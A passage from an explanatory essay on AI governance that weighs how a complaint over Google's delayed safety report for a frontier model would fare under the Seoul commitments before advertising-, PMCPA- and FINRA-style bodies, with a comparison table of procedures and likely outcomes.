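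The critics have a stronger case under paragraph VIII, which requires companies to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Nolan and Kahn (2025) report in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that in April Google did not answer direct questions about whether British or American government institutes had evaluated the model. In August Google told TIME that the UK's AI Security Institute had received the model, though only after its release, and named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the other testers. Google could argue that paragraph VIII calls for a general account of its process, not a list for every model.

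The separate promise to "publicly report" capabilities and limitations has no deadline, so a panel would have to decide whether 22 days was too long. It would probably reject the "experimental" label as an excuse, since hundreds of millions of people could use the model for free. The critics might have had a stronger case under the 2023 White House commitments, which are more specific about safety reports.

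PauseAI's British director told TIME that the group had focused on Google because it was nearby. xAI had also signed the Seoul commitments, but had published no safety report for Grok 4. A tribunal that heard only one case that summer could easily have judged Google and missed a worse offender.

### The same complaint before three bodies

| | Advertising-style body | PMCPA-style body | FINRA-style body |
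|---|---|---|---|
| Who could start the case | Its staff, a rival or a public-interest group, and in Britain anyone | Anyone, including PauseAI | Its staff, perhaps after a tip |
| Rule | Advertising claims need evidence | The Seoul text, if Google had accepted it as a code | A binding rule with a publication date |
| Evidence | Support for safety claims on sales pages | Release dates, each model card and Google's written answers | Test logs, internal emails and sworn testimony |
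| Main dispute | Whether Google had advertised the model's safety | What "deploying" and paragraph VIII mean | Whether Google finished its tests in time |
| Likely result | No case, or changed wording | A published finding, an undertaking and a small charge | A settlement with published findings and a fine |

The advertising body would probably have rejected the complaint. Google promoted the model as beating rivals on benchmarks by "meaningful margins", and a panel could have tested that claim without learning anything about safety reports.

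A PMCPA-style panel would have suited the critics much better. It might well have cleared Google on paragraph I and found a breach of paragraph VIII, though the paragraph VIII decision could have gone either way. The charge for one accepted breach would have been £5,000, a trivial sum for Google. A published ruling that a free public release counts as deployment, whatever the company calls it, would have been more useful. But at the PMCPA's recent average pace, a complaint made on 9 April would have been decided in about December, and Google had published its longer report by the end of June.

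FINRA-style investigators could have found out whether Bankston's suspicion was right by demanding the test records. They could also have opened a case on Grok 4 without waiting for a complaint. But the fine might have been small, since FINRA's fines and recovered profits in 2024 averaged little more than $100,000 per new action. Appeals could also have outlasted Grok 4.

None of these procedures would have stopped Google from releasing the model on 25 March. The rule would have had to require the safety report before public access, and someone would have had to check that Google had filed it.
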